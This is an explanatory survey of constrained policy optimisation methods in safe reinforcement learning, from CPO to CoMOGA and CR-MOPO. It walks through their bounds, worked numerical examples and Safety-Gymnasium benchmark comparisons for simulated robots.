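Suppose the policy initially takes action a 30% of the time in the starting situation, and sometimes takes it in the other situation too. As long as the policy sometimes takes a in the other situation, going there more often would raise the expected cost. An update that puts cost reduction first therefore never raises the 30%, and the reward stays at or below 30% of what is possible, even if CPO solves each update exactly. Wagner and colleagues also found low cost and poor reward in experiments with a limit of zero.

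### Cost shaping

To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues apply the limit to a larger cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is never negative. In their experiments, C charges the robot 1 for each step that it spends in an unsafe state. Δ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. A small neural network predicts this probability and gets further training at every iteration. If it predicts a 30% chance, for instance, the robot pays 0.3 immediately. Keeping the total of C⁺ under the limit also keeps the total of C under it, and the robot gets a warning before it reaches the unsafe region. The added cost also makes the learning signal smoother, since C alone is zero almost everywhere if unsafe states are rare.

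### How strong is the guarantee?

Achiam and colleagues prove that after one CPO update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The excess term comes from the error bound above, because an average KL divergence of δ keeps the average of D(s) at or below √(δ/2). For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess term is about 140 cost units. This value of ε is modest, since a policy choosing between two actions with cost advantages of +0.7 and −0.7 reaches about 0.1 when it raises the probability of one from 50% to 57%.

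If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 anyway, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the excess term to about 560 for the same ε. The discounted total could be at most 200, or 400 with cost shaping, and the cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. The theorem also assumes that CPO solves the optimisation problem for each update exactly, using exact advantages.

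The bound is weak mainly because of the factor (1 − γ)². *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) proves that the matching bound on the reward becomes useless as γ approaches 1, even when divided by the effective length of the task. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) points out that TRPO and its relatives nevertheless work best with γ close to 1.

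Dai and Gluzman replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a number that depends on how quickly the starting situation stops mattering. For a system with two situations, where the influence of the starting situation halves at every step, this number is at most about 2 when γ is 0.99, while the original factor is 100. The possible excess then falls from 140 to about 2.8. Zhang and Ross derive a similar bound for the long-run average reward, based on how many steps the policy typically takes to get from one situation to another. But they call its coefficient impractical to calculate for high-dimensional problems, so a tighter bound does not easily give a usable safety margin for a robot.

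In practice, then, confidence in CPO has to come from the line search and from experiments.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running fast around a large circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. The strip has no walls, so only the cost for leaving it discourages the robot from doing so. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb it collects.

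Achiam and colleagues trained a point-shaped robot and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid only on Circle. The limit in Circle was 5 for the point robot and 10 for the others. In Gather, it was 0.1 for the point robot, or roughly one bomb in every ten attempts, and 0.2 for the ant. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

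CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five settings. For the point robot, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. TRPO, which ignores costs, exceeded the limits, so the tasks involved a trade-off between reward and cost. These results mostly concern the shaped cost C⁺, because CPO was controlling that cost. In a separate test on the ant, CPO came close to meeting the limit on the true cost without cost shaping, and shaping brought it closer.

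The results also depended on tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to change a setting in the estimator of cost advantages, because with the original setting CPO greatly overestimated the length of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Such an overestimate can make a correction too small. For example, if a policy is 0.1 above its limit and the estimated cost gradient is twice its true length, CPO's step makes only half the correction needed.

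### Comparison with multipliers and fixed penalties

Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with a primal-dual method that had the same trust region and line search. The only important difference was how each method set ν. CPO computes it afresh at every update, while the primal-dual method starts from the previous value and changes it by 0.01 times the gap between the expected cost and the limit. If the cost stays 10 units over the limit, ν rises by only 0.1 per update, so the primal-dual method takes 20 updates to raise ν from 0 to 2, whereas CPO would use 2 immediately if that were the right value.

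The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. In the Circle task, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO generally stayed closer to the limit without earning less reward.

Starting with a high multiplier avoids early violations but can reduce the reward. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000, the point robot met the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. Since the expected cost can't fall below zero, a cost limit of 5 means the multiplier can drop by at most 0.05 per update, so getting from 1,000 to near zero would take about 20,000 updates.

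Later work gave little support to CPO's advantage over primal-dual training. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the comparison "complicated". Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that CPO exceeded the limits on nearly all tasks in a harder set, while primal-dual methods mostly met them.

Achiam and colleagues last compared CPO with fixed penalties. They trained the ant on Circle using TRPO, with the reward minus a fixed coefficient times the shaped cost as the objective. (The 2017 paper prints a plus sign, which Achiam's thesis corrects.) With a coefficient of 1, the ant pursued the reward as if there were no limit and incurred huge costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a suitable weight on the cost by itself. The experiment shows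 that training is sensitive to the coefficient, but not that every fixed coefficient fails, because the only other value tried was 50 and one between 1 and 5 might have worked.

Every experiment had one limit. The formula for λ and ν and the published recovery step also cover only that case. With several limits, CPO has to solve the dual numerically. If two limits are broken and their cost gradients point in opposite directions, no small step lowers both costs.

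## Which later methods enforce limits better than CPO?

Several later methods keep closer to their limits than CPO, though none is best on every task. CPO has most trouble near the limit, where Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that it tends to swing back and forth across the limit and overshoot it. They say this happens because the limit has no effect on an update until the policy is close to it, and CPO then relies on noisy estimates of how the update will change the cost. This fits the 2019 results of Ray and colleagues, in which CPO broke its limits on nearly all of the harder tasks.

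Those tasks come from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released. Most newer comparisons use its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for entering hazards. In the locomotion tasks, it earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. The OmniSafe software library contains many of the competing methods, so researchers can run them on the same tasks with the same code.

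### Reward first, then the limit

PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimisation, 2020) splits CPO's problem in two. It first takes the step that TRPO would take, ignoring the limit. If the resulting policy breaks the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy that doesn't.

In the previous section's example, the reward gradient is (4, 0), the cost gradient is (1, −1) and the policy is exactly at its limit. PCPO's reward step is (0.141, 0), and projecting out its component along the cost gradient leaves (0.071, 0.071). CPO's step, (0.1, 0.1), has the same direction but is 1.4 times as long, so it raises the reward by 0.40, against 0.28 for PCPO. The projection shortens PCPO's step, so PCPO uses only half the KL divergence the trust region allows.

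When the policy is well above its limit, PCPO takes a longer step than CPO. If the excess is 0.3, PCPO's step is (−0.079, 0.221), which removes all of the estimated excess. CPO's recovery step removes only 0.2 because it must stay inside the trust region. PCPO's step is about 1.7 times as long as the trust region allows, so the estimates it relies on may no longer be accurate.

CUP (constrained update projection, 2022) also takes a reward step and then projects, but it uses ordinary gradients and never needs the matrix H. Its projection requires

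estimated cost + β × (average KL divergence from the current policy) ≤ d

so a bigger change to the policy has to leave a bigger safety margin. Achiam and colleagues had derived a margin of this kind for CPO and dropped it because it made the steps tiny. CUP brings it back with an adjustable β.

FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space, 2020) starts by ignoring the neural network. If a policy could give any probability to any action in each situation, the best update would be

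π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ)

where A and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost, ν is the price of the limit and λ is the price of the trust region. Suppose a policy goes fast or slow with equal probability. Going fast has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +1, going slow has −2 and −1, and λ is 4. With ν = 0, the formula raises the probability of going fast to 73%. With ν = 1 it becomes 62%, with ν = 2 it stays at 50%, and with ν = 3 it falls to 38%. A network usually can't match such probabilities in every situation, so FOCOPS trains it to come as close as possible in KL divergence.

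The result depends on having the right multiplier ν. In the *CSPO* experiments, FOCOPS and CUP both adjusted their multipliers gradually, as primal-dual methods do. Milosevic and colleagues also group the two with the Lagrangian methods, which earned high rewards in their tests but broke the limits a lot during training.

CRPO (2021) needs neither a multiplier nor a projection. It improves the reward while every limit holds, and otherwise lowers a cost that is over its limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes this as switching between reward and constraint. Switching is simple, but the policy keeps crossing the limit. If both kinds of step fill the trust region in the running example and the gradients stay the same, a reward step from the limit raises the cost by 0.14, and the next step lowers it by 0.20. Together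 they gain 0.17 in reward, whereas two CPO steps would gain 0.80.

### A trust region that narrows towards the limit

C-TRPO (constrained TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues introduced, has no separate condition for the limit. It builds the limit into the distance that defines the trust region. If m is the policy's current slack and x is the estimated rise in cost, the distance to a new policy is

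KL divergence + β · [x − (m − x) log(m / (m − x))]

and it is infinite if x is larger than m. The added term is zero when the cost stays the same, and it rises ever more steeply as x approaches m. A policy that would use up most of the slack therefore counts as far away, even if it behaves almost like the current one.

To compute a step, C-TRPO approximates this distance by a quadratic, which replaces H with H + (β/m)bbᵀ, where b is the cost gradient. As the slack shrinks, moving along b uses up more of the trust region, but moving parallel to the limit does not. The table shows this effect in the running example with β = 1.

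| Slack | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | C-TRPO: reward | C-TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.57 | +0.14 | +0.46 | +0.06 |
| 0.1 | +0.55 | +0.10 | +0.41 | +0.009 |
| 0.01 | +0.42 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +0.001 |

When a policy is close to its cost limit, CPO uses all the remaining slack in one step, while C-TRPO uses less than a tenth of it. A small error in the estimated cost is therefore enough to push CPO over the limit, but C-TRPO leaves some margin for such errors.

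C-TRPO still breaks its limits at times because it has to estimate the distance. With the exact distance, a policy that started within the limits would never break them. When a violation happens, C-TRPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost, as CPO's recovery step does. In the experiments, it continued until the cost had fallen to 80% of the limit, which left the policy some slack when reward steps resumed.

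Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a safe policy stays safe and training converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the parameters can represent every possible policy. Neither assumption holds for the robots in their experiments.

In a comparison of ten methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, C-TRPO on average finished within the limits and earned close to the highest rewards, while CPO and CUP finished above the limits. C-TRPO's total violations during training were about the same as PCPO's and clearly lower than those of the other methods with high rewards. P3O, which applies a fixed penalty for exceeding a limit, had a lower total than C-TRPO but also earned less reward.

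### Why a multiplier lags and overshoots

PPO-Lagrangian, the usual primal-dual baseline, trains the policy with PPO on the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts λ after each batch. PPO keeps updates small by ignoring any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. Like CUP, PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need H.

The weakness is that λ depends on the sum of past violations rather than the current one. In the running example, a small step on the reward minus λ times the cost changes the cost in proportion to 4 − 2λ, so the correct value of λ is 2, which keeps the cost constant. Suppose the policy starts at its limit with λ = 0 and the gradients stay the same.

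1. The cost rises above the limit, and λ begins to climb.
2. When λ reaches 2, the cost stops rising. But it is now at its highest point, so λ keeps climbing.
3. When the cost gets back to the limit, λ is 4, twice the right price. The cost therefore continues to fall, and the policy gives up reward that the limit would have allowed.
4. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls back to 0, and the cycle starts again.

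With small steps, these swings never die out. A higher learning rate for λ makes them smaller and quicker but does not damp them.

A PID controller, a standard tool for holding something like a temperature or a speed steady, does damp them. CPPO-PID (2020) applies the idea to λ. If Δ is the current excess over the limit, negative when there is slack, then

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I (sum of all Δ so far) + K_D max(0, Δ − previous Δ))

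The K_I term acts as the ordinary multiplier. The K_P term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The K_D term raises λ while the cost is rising, so it can act before the policy reaches the limit. In the example, any positive K_P makes the swings die out. CPPO-PID also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so a large λ doesn't produce a huge update. But the developer has three settings to tune.

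CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, 2026) keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over its limit. The effective price is

λ + α · max(0, Δ) / |b|²

where b is again the cost gradient. The shortest step that would bring the estimated cost back to the limit is −(Δ/|b|²)b, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to aim for. The correction works like the K_P term of a PID controller, except that it applies only above the limit and is weaker where the cost is steep. On a steep slope a short step is enough, and a fixed K_P might overshoot.

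The paper proves three things about CSPO:

- The correction doesn't change the set of candidate solutions (the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum), because it is zero whenever the policy meets its limit.
- An idealised version gets within ε of such a point in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁶. Halving the error can therefore take 64 times as many steps.
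- A small enough step reduces the excess if it is above a threshold, roughly the product of the largest reward and cost gradient lengths divided by α.

In the running example, the threshold in the third result is about 19 cost units when α is 0.3. For violations smaller than this, optimising the reward may still raise the cost until λ has grown, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Results with a common limit

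*CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows average results near the end of training on two of the tasks, leaving out the most extreme runs. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to run without going too fast. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. APPO (2023) is similar to CSPO, but its correction doesn't depend on how steep the cost is.

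| Method | Humanoid reward | Humanoid cost | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PCPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| C-TRPO | 5,451 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6,415 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| CPPO-PID | 6,417 | 26.4 | 6.4 | 25.1 |
| APPO | 6,093 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| CSPO | 6,497 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

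CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks. CPO exceeded it on PointGoal, CarGoal (27.4), CarButton (33.3) and Hopper (28.1). C-TRPO did worse than in its own paper, exceeding the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, including CarButton (34.8). CPPO-PID was among the best on Humanoid but got very little reward on navigation, perhaps because its settings didn't suit those tasks.

CSPO didn't always earn the highest reward. On HalfCheetah, another running task, it earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also met the limit. CSPO may have benefited from tuning, since its α was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, whereas PPO-Lagrangian used the same learning rate for λ on every task.

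The paper also measures how long each method took to get back within the limit after a violation, in epochs of 20,000 simulated steps. On PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average, APPO 4.1, CPPO-PID 6.5, PPO-Lagrangian 7.1 and FOCOPS 21.5. On Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, APPO was faster than CSPO. Most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian therefore seems to come from responding to the current excess, and less of it from adjusting for steepness. Faster recovery doesn't always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 14.0, but they averaged 123 and 122 violations respectively.

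### Limiting rare bad outcomes

All of these methods limit the expected cost, which is a poor guide to the worst cases. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, which were the worst eighth in the paper's experiments. Kim and Oh assume that an episode's total cost follows a normal distribution, so the CVaR for the worst eighth is the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations.

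Suppose two policies both have an average cost of 10, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other has a standard deviation of 10. Their CVaRs are 13.3 and 26.5. A limit of 15 on the expected cost allows both policies, while the same limit on CVaR allows only the first.

TRC computes its updates much as CPO does, with CVaR in place of the expected cost. To estimate the standard deviation, it also trains a network to predict the square of the total cost. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but the algorithm drops the bound's error term and relies on the trust region, as CPO does. TRC's limit is therefore approximate too, and it also depends on the bell-curve assumption.

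On Safety Gym navigation tasks with three robots and a CVaR limit of 0.025 violations per time step, TRC kept CVaR between 0.016 and 0.019. CPO's average violation rate was at most 0.021, but its CVaR was between 0.041 and 0.058. A policy can thus stay under the limit on average and still exceed it in its worst episodes.

They then ran policies trained in simulation on a real wheeled robot, for ten episodes each. CPO's policy hit an obstacle in four episodes and TRC's in none. This suggests that TRC's policy is safer but is far from conclusive, since two equally safe policies would produce a split this uneven about 9% of the time. The bell curve is also a doubtful fit for this task. A collision ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, so a few episodes could have costs far above the rest.

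### Treating risk as a second objective

Cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), by Hao and colleagues, removes the threshold altogether. It gives each situation a risk score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the score is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a situation scores 0.90 if the first violation is certain to come in 10 steps, 0.37 if it is certain to come in 100, and 0 if the policy will never cause one. The full version also accounts for the severity of violations. The score starts to rise well before the robot reaches a hazard, unlike a cost that applies only inside the hazard.

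CCPO treats lower risk as a second objective. When the reward and risk gradients conflict, it projects each off the other, as PCGrad does. It then adds the results with weights that make their contributions equally long. If the direction that lowers risk is (−1, 1) in the running example, this gives

0.26 · (2, 2) + 0.74 · (0, 1) = (0.52, 1.26)

This update bisects the angle between the original gradients, so it has the same direction as Nash-MTL's. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, CCPO follows only the one that lowers risk. If they don't conflict, it adds them, with an adjustable weight on the risk gradient.

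If its step were scaled to the same length as CPO's, CCPO would raise the reward by 0.22 and lower the cost by 0.08. CPO at its cost limit would raise the reward by 0.40 and leave the cost unchanged. Like PCGrad, CCPO gives up reward for safety even when no limit requires it.

Hao and colleagues prove that every update that resolves a conflict improves both reward and risk if the gradients are exact and not directly opposed, and the step size is below 1/(2L), where L is the larger of the two objectives' curvature limits. The step-size limit doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients.

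A second theorem shows that CCPO gets within any chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable risk in a finite number of steps and then stays there. The theorem assumes that the risk gradient can be small only when the risk is close to its minimum. This assumption has support when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, but not when it is a neural network. The lowest achievable risk may also be higher than a developer would accept, and CCPO has no setting for a maximum acceptable risk.

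One test of CCPO has a known best solution. A car must brake before it reaches an obstacle, while keeping the total penalty for speed and for hard or jerky braking as low as possible. CCPO and CPO both stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, but CCPO's penalty was on average 1.05% above the optimum, compared with 39% for CPO. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP each failed to stop in time from at least one position.

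On the Safety-Gymnasium task CarGoal, CCPO had a violation rate of 0.5% and a reward of 28.6, compared with 46.9% and 12.7 for CPO and 48.5% and 25.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison favours CCPO because the other two methods control average cost, and a policy can keep its average cost within the limit but still violate a constraint in many episodes. Hao and colleagues also don't state what cost limit they gave the other methods. On RacecarGoal, CCPO had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.5% against 26.1%) but also a lower reward (13.9 against 17.7).

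CPO's reward on CarGoal varies widely between papers. It was 12.7 in Hao and colleagues' runs but 26.7 in those reported in *CSPO*, where CPO's average cost was only slightly over the limit. This 14-point difference is nearly as large as CCPO's lead over CPO, so much of that lead may come from how Hao and colleagues set up and trained CPO.

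## Can one update serve several objectives and several limits?

Many tasks have several objectives and several limits. A walking robot, for example, should follow speed commands and save energy, but it must also keep its balance and stay upright. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other safe policy dominates it. Removing the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front can miss some safe Pareto optimal policies. As Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a policy can be safe Pareto optimal even though an unsafe policy dominates it.

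### Turning objectives into minimum gains

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced CoMOGA (constrained multi-objective gradient aggregator) in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. CoMOGA treats objectives and limits in the same way, by requiring the update to achieve a minimum gain on each objective.

With a single objective, this changes nothing. If g is the gradient of a reward, the best step of length ε raises the reward by about ε|g|. The shortest step that raises the reward by at least ε|g| is the same step. With several objectives, CoMOGA asks for a fraction ωᵢ of this gain for objective i, where the preference weights ωᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. It then finds the step x that solves

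minimise |x|² subject to gᵢ·x ≥ ωᵢ ε|gᵢ| for every objective i, and c_k + b_k·x ≤ 0 for every limit k

where c_k is the current cost minus its limit and b_k is the gradient of that cost. A problem of this kind, with a squared length to minimise and straight-line conditions, is called a quadratic program. If the solution is longer than ε, CoMOGA shortens it to ε. For a real policy it usually measures length with the matrix H, as CPO does.

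Suppose that ε is 0.1, H is the identity matrix, there are no limits yet, and the reward gradients are gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1). With equal preferences, the shortest step that achieves both gains is (0.05, 0.121). Shortening it to length 0.1 gives (0.038, 0.092). Its direction, (0.38, 0.92), bisects the angle between the gradients, as Nash-MTL's update does. The table shows the results for other preferences.

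| Preference for A and B | Step | Change in A's reward | Change in B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.28 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.059, 0.080) | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.038, 0.092) | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | (0.015, 0.099) | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0 | +0.10 |

Each required gain is proportional to the length of the gradient, so changing a reward's units doesn't change the step. CoMOGA forbids any loss on B even when the user cares only about A, so it follows A's gradient with the component along B's removed. Following A's full gradient would raise A's reward by 0.40. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that because no objective may fall, the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the safe Pareto front.

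Now add a cost with gradient (3, −1), and suppose the policy is exactly at the cost's limit. The equal-preference step would raise this cost by 0.022. The shortest step that also stays within the limit is (0.05, 0.15), or (0.032, 0.095) after shortening. It raises A's reward by 0.13 and B's by 0.06 and leaves the cost unchanged. Shortening a step reduces the gains but can't break a limit that the policy currently meets, as long as the straight-line estimates are accurate.

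Sometimes the conditions contradict each other. If the cost gradient were (0, 1) and the policy had 0.05 of slack, the limit would allow an upward move of at most 0.05, but the two gains together would require 0.121. The quadratic program then has no solution and CoMOGA leaves the policy unchanged, although the smaller step (0.02, 0.05) would improve both objectives within the limit. Such conflicts should be rare in a network with thousands of parameters and only a few gradients.

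### Recovering when several limits are broken

If any limit is broken, CoMOGA stops requiring gains in the objectives and takes the shortest step that should bring every cost back within its limit. CPO's recovery step handles a single limit, and CPO uses it only when no step in the trust region can bring the cost back within that limit.

Treating the limits together matters when reducing one cost raises another. Suppose two costs have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and each is 0.03 over its limit. Moving by (−0.03, 0) would bring the first cost back to its limit but double the excess on the second. CoMOGA's step, (−0.03, −0.06), brings both back to their limits. The recovery step draws on earlier work, including a 2023 method by Kim, Lee and Oh for training that starts with several limits already exceeded.

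Primal-dual methods have their own difficulties with many limits. If two limits cover nearly the same danger, both multipliers rise and push the policy about twice as hard. If two limits conflict, their pushes partly cancel. GradS (gradient shaping, 2024) adjusts the gradients of the limits within a primal-dual method to address both problems.

### What CoMOGA's convergence theorem covers

Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a safe Pareto optimal policy. The theorem assumes that:

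- there are finitely many situations and actions, and the policy can set the probability of each action in each situation separately
- some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition)
- the step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The proof uses the fact that every CoMOGA update is a weighted sum of the reward gradients minus a weighted sum of the cost gradients. If the reward weights settle at fixed values, the policy converges to the best safe policy for a weighted sum of the objectives with those weights. In this setting, optimising a fixed weighted sum could also have found that policy, and the weights may differ from the user's preferences.

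Part of the proof looks incomplete. Kim and colleagues argue that the shrinking step sizes make the policy converge, which in turn makes the weights converge. But shrinking steps alone don't guarantee that the policy converges, because steps whose sizes add up to infinity can keep moving it indefinitely.

They also derive a convergence rate for a version that tolerates small violations. After T updates, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation are both at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound takes four times as many updates. The constant includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99.

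The experiments also depart from the quadratic program because, with the published settings, the modified version stretches short steps to length ε as well as shortening long ones. When the objectives agree, a stretched step can cross a limit that the original step would have reached but not crossed.

### How CoMOGA performs against weighted sums and multipliers

Kim and colleagues trained a single network that takes the preference weights as an input, so a user can choose a trade-off after training. At each iteration, they sampled several preferences, computed CoMOGA's step for each, and trained the network to imitate the resulting policies. They scored the set of safe policies by its hypervolume and sparsity. Hypervolume grows as the policies reach better trade-offs and cover more of the front, and sparsity is low when the policies are evenly spread.

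Two tasks involved legged robots with two objectives (following speed commands and saving energy) and three limits (on balance, height and the timing of foot contacts). Four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium had two objectives and one or two limits. CoMOGA met every limit and had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks, with the lowest sparsity on four. The other methods handled limits with multipliers:

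- LP3, an earlier method for several objectives and limits, did about as well as CoMOGA on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one. It also broke a limit on at least one navigation task.
- PD-MORL, which trains on weighted sums, also broke a limit on at least one navigation task.
- CAPQL, another weighted-sum method, kept within the limits on navigation but performed poorly on the tasks with a single robot.

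These methods use different learning algorithms, so a second comparison on the legged robots is more informative. When Kim and colleagues replaced only CoMOGA's minimum gains with a weighted sum, the robots still met their limits but the hypervolume fell. When they kept the minimum gains but handled the limits with multipliers, the costs became unstable.

The hypervolume covers a whole range of preferences, so one badly chosen weight can't explain the weighted sum's lower score. Differences in scale might explain part of it, since CoMOGA corrects for gradient lengths and a weighted sum does not.

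Adding multipliers to a gradient rule works less well. In the preprint of the same paper, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) combined CAGrad with multipliers. With this combination, the four-legged robot broke one of its limits, and the two-legged robot met all three but had a much lower hypervolume than with CoMOGA. On tasks without limits, CAGrad found trade-offs similar to CoMOGA's, which suggests that much of CoMOGA's advantage over CAGrad comes from how it handles limits. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on three of the six tasks without limits, a smaller lead than it had on tasks with limits.

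The quadratic program adds almost no time to training. It has one unknown per objective or limit, and solving it took about 0.014 seconds of an update that lasted 9 to 11 seconds. Calculations with H took 13% to 18% of the time. On a navigation task with one robot, CoMOGA trained in 17.5 hours, compared with just under 17 for each of the weighted-sum methods and 24 for LP3.

### When to stop projecting and put safety first

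CoMOGA ignores its objectives as soon as any cost exceeds its limit. CRPO does the same with its single reward, and it can waste effort by switching back and forth at the limit. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) soften the switch in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PCRPO, puts a band around the limit. With a limit of 25 and a band of 5 on each side, it works as follows:

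- Below 20, PCRPO follows the reward gradient alone.
- Between 20 and 30, it improves both reward and safety. If the two gradients conflict, it projects each off the other and averages the results. Otherwise it averages them as they are.
- Above 30, it only lowers the cost.

Inside the band, PCRPO combines a reward gradient of (4, 0) and a safety direction of (−1, 1) into the update (1, 1.5), which is half of PCGrad's. If the policy stays in the band and every step reaches the edge of the trust region from the earlier CPO example, two PCRPO steps raise the reward by 0.63, compared with 0.17 for two CRPO steps from the limit and 0.80 for two CPO steps. PCRPO therefore avoids most of CRPO's waste but, like PCGrad, gains less reward than CPO.

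Gu and colleagues argue for projection because its result is longer than the plain average of the two gradients. That shows the step is larger, but not that its direction is better. They also report that PCRPO beat a version using the original PCGrad rule, but they describe that rule as projecting only one of the two gradients. PCGrad projects both, so the experiment doesn't show an improvement over PCGrad.

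PCRPO earned more reward and incurred less cost than CRPO on two tasks in which simulated bodies walk or stand up. On a hopping robot, it earned more reward than PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian while staying safe, and on a four-legged robot it earned a similar amount. In the comparison with CRPO, however, Gu and colleagues started enforcing the limit only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. These results therefore describe the policies reached by the end of training and don't show that a robot would be safe while it learned.

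PCRPO has a single reward. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) proposes CR-MOPO (constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimisation) for several objectives. While no estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, CR-MOPO improves the objectives. Once one does, CR-MOPO lowers that cost and ignores everything else. It has no band in which it balances safety against the objectives. If several costs are too high, it may choose any one of them to lower, which can make another violation worse, as in the example with two conflicting costs.

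The objective step resembles CAGrad's. It maximises

minᵢ ξᵢ(gᵢ·x) − ½ψ₁ xᵀHx − ½ψ₂|x − v|²

where ξᵢ is the preference for objective i and v is the weighted average of the gradients. The setting ψ₁ charges for changes in the policy's behaviour, and ψ₂ charges for moving away from v. Like CAGrad, this rule reduces conflict without always removing it. For gA and gB with equal preferences and H as the identity matrix, B's reward falls whenever ψ₂ is above 1.

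Gu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, CR-MOPO's constraint violation and its distance from a Pareto optimal policy both shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. But the guarantee applies only to a policy drawn at random from those that training visited while the estimated costs were within tolerance. It also measures the distance using whichever weights on the objectives make it smallest, so a policy that is nearly the best on one objective counts as close even if it does badly on the others.

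In experiments, CR-MOPO beat CRPO on a running robot with a tight cost limit. A variant that kept the limit but also treated the cost as an objective did better still. Gu and colleagues suggest that the extra objective moves the policy away from the edge of the safe region, where small errors lead to violations and forced corrections. This is a practical reason to keep lowering a cost that already meets its limit, even though doing so gives up some reward in theory.

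They also compared CR-MOPO with LP3 on a simulated walker. LP3 scored about 250 for moving and 800 for height. In the journal version, CR-MOPO scored over 600 for moving and over 800 for height, but in the preprint by Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), these two scores are swapped. CR-MOPO moved much better than LP3 in both versions, but if the preprint is right, it may have scored lower than LP3 for height. As with PCRPO, training ignored the limits at first, for 40 epochs on most tasks.

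### Can training avoid every violation?

With CoMOGA, PCRPO and CR-MOPO, the policy can break limits during training, and the method then corrects it. In 2026, Li and colleagues published what they believe are the first sample-efficient algorithms for several objectives that keep every policy used in training within the limits. The guarantee holds with high probability and covers limits on both the total cost of an episode and the cost at a single step.

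To use the algorithm, the developer must know a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and its exact expected costs. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious, rule-based controller could serve as this policy for a self-driving car. They also assume finitely many situations and actions, though the algorithm doesn't require knowledge of the rewards, the costs or how actions change the situation.

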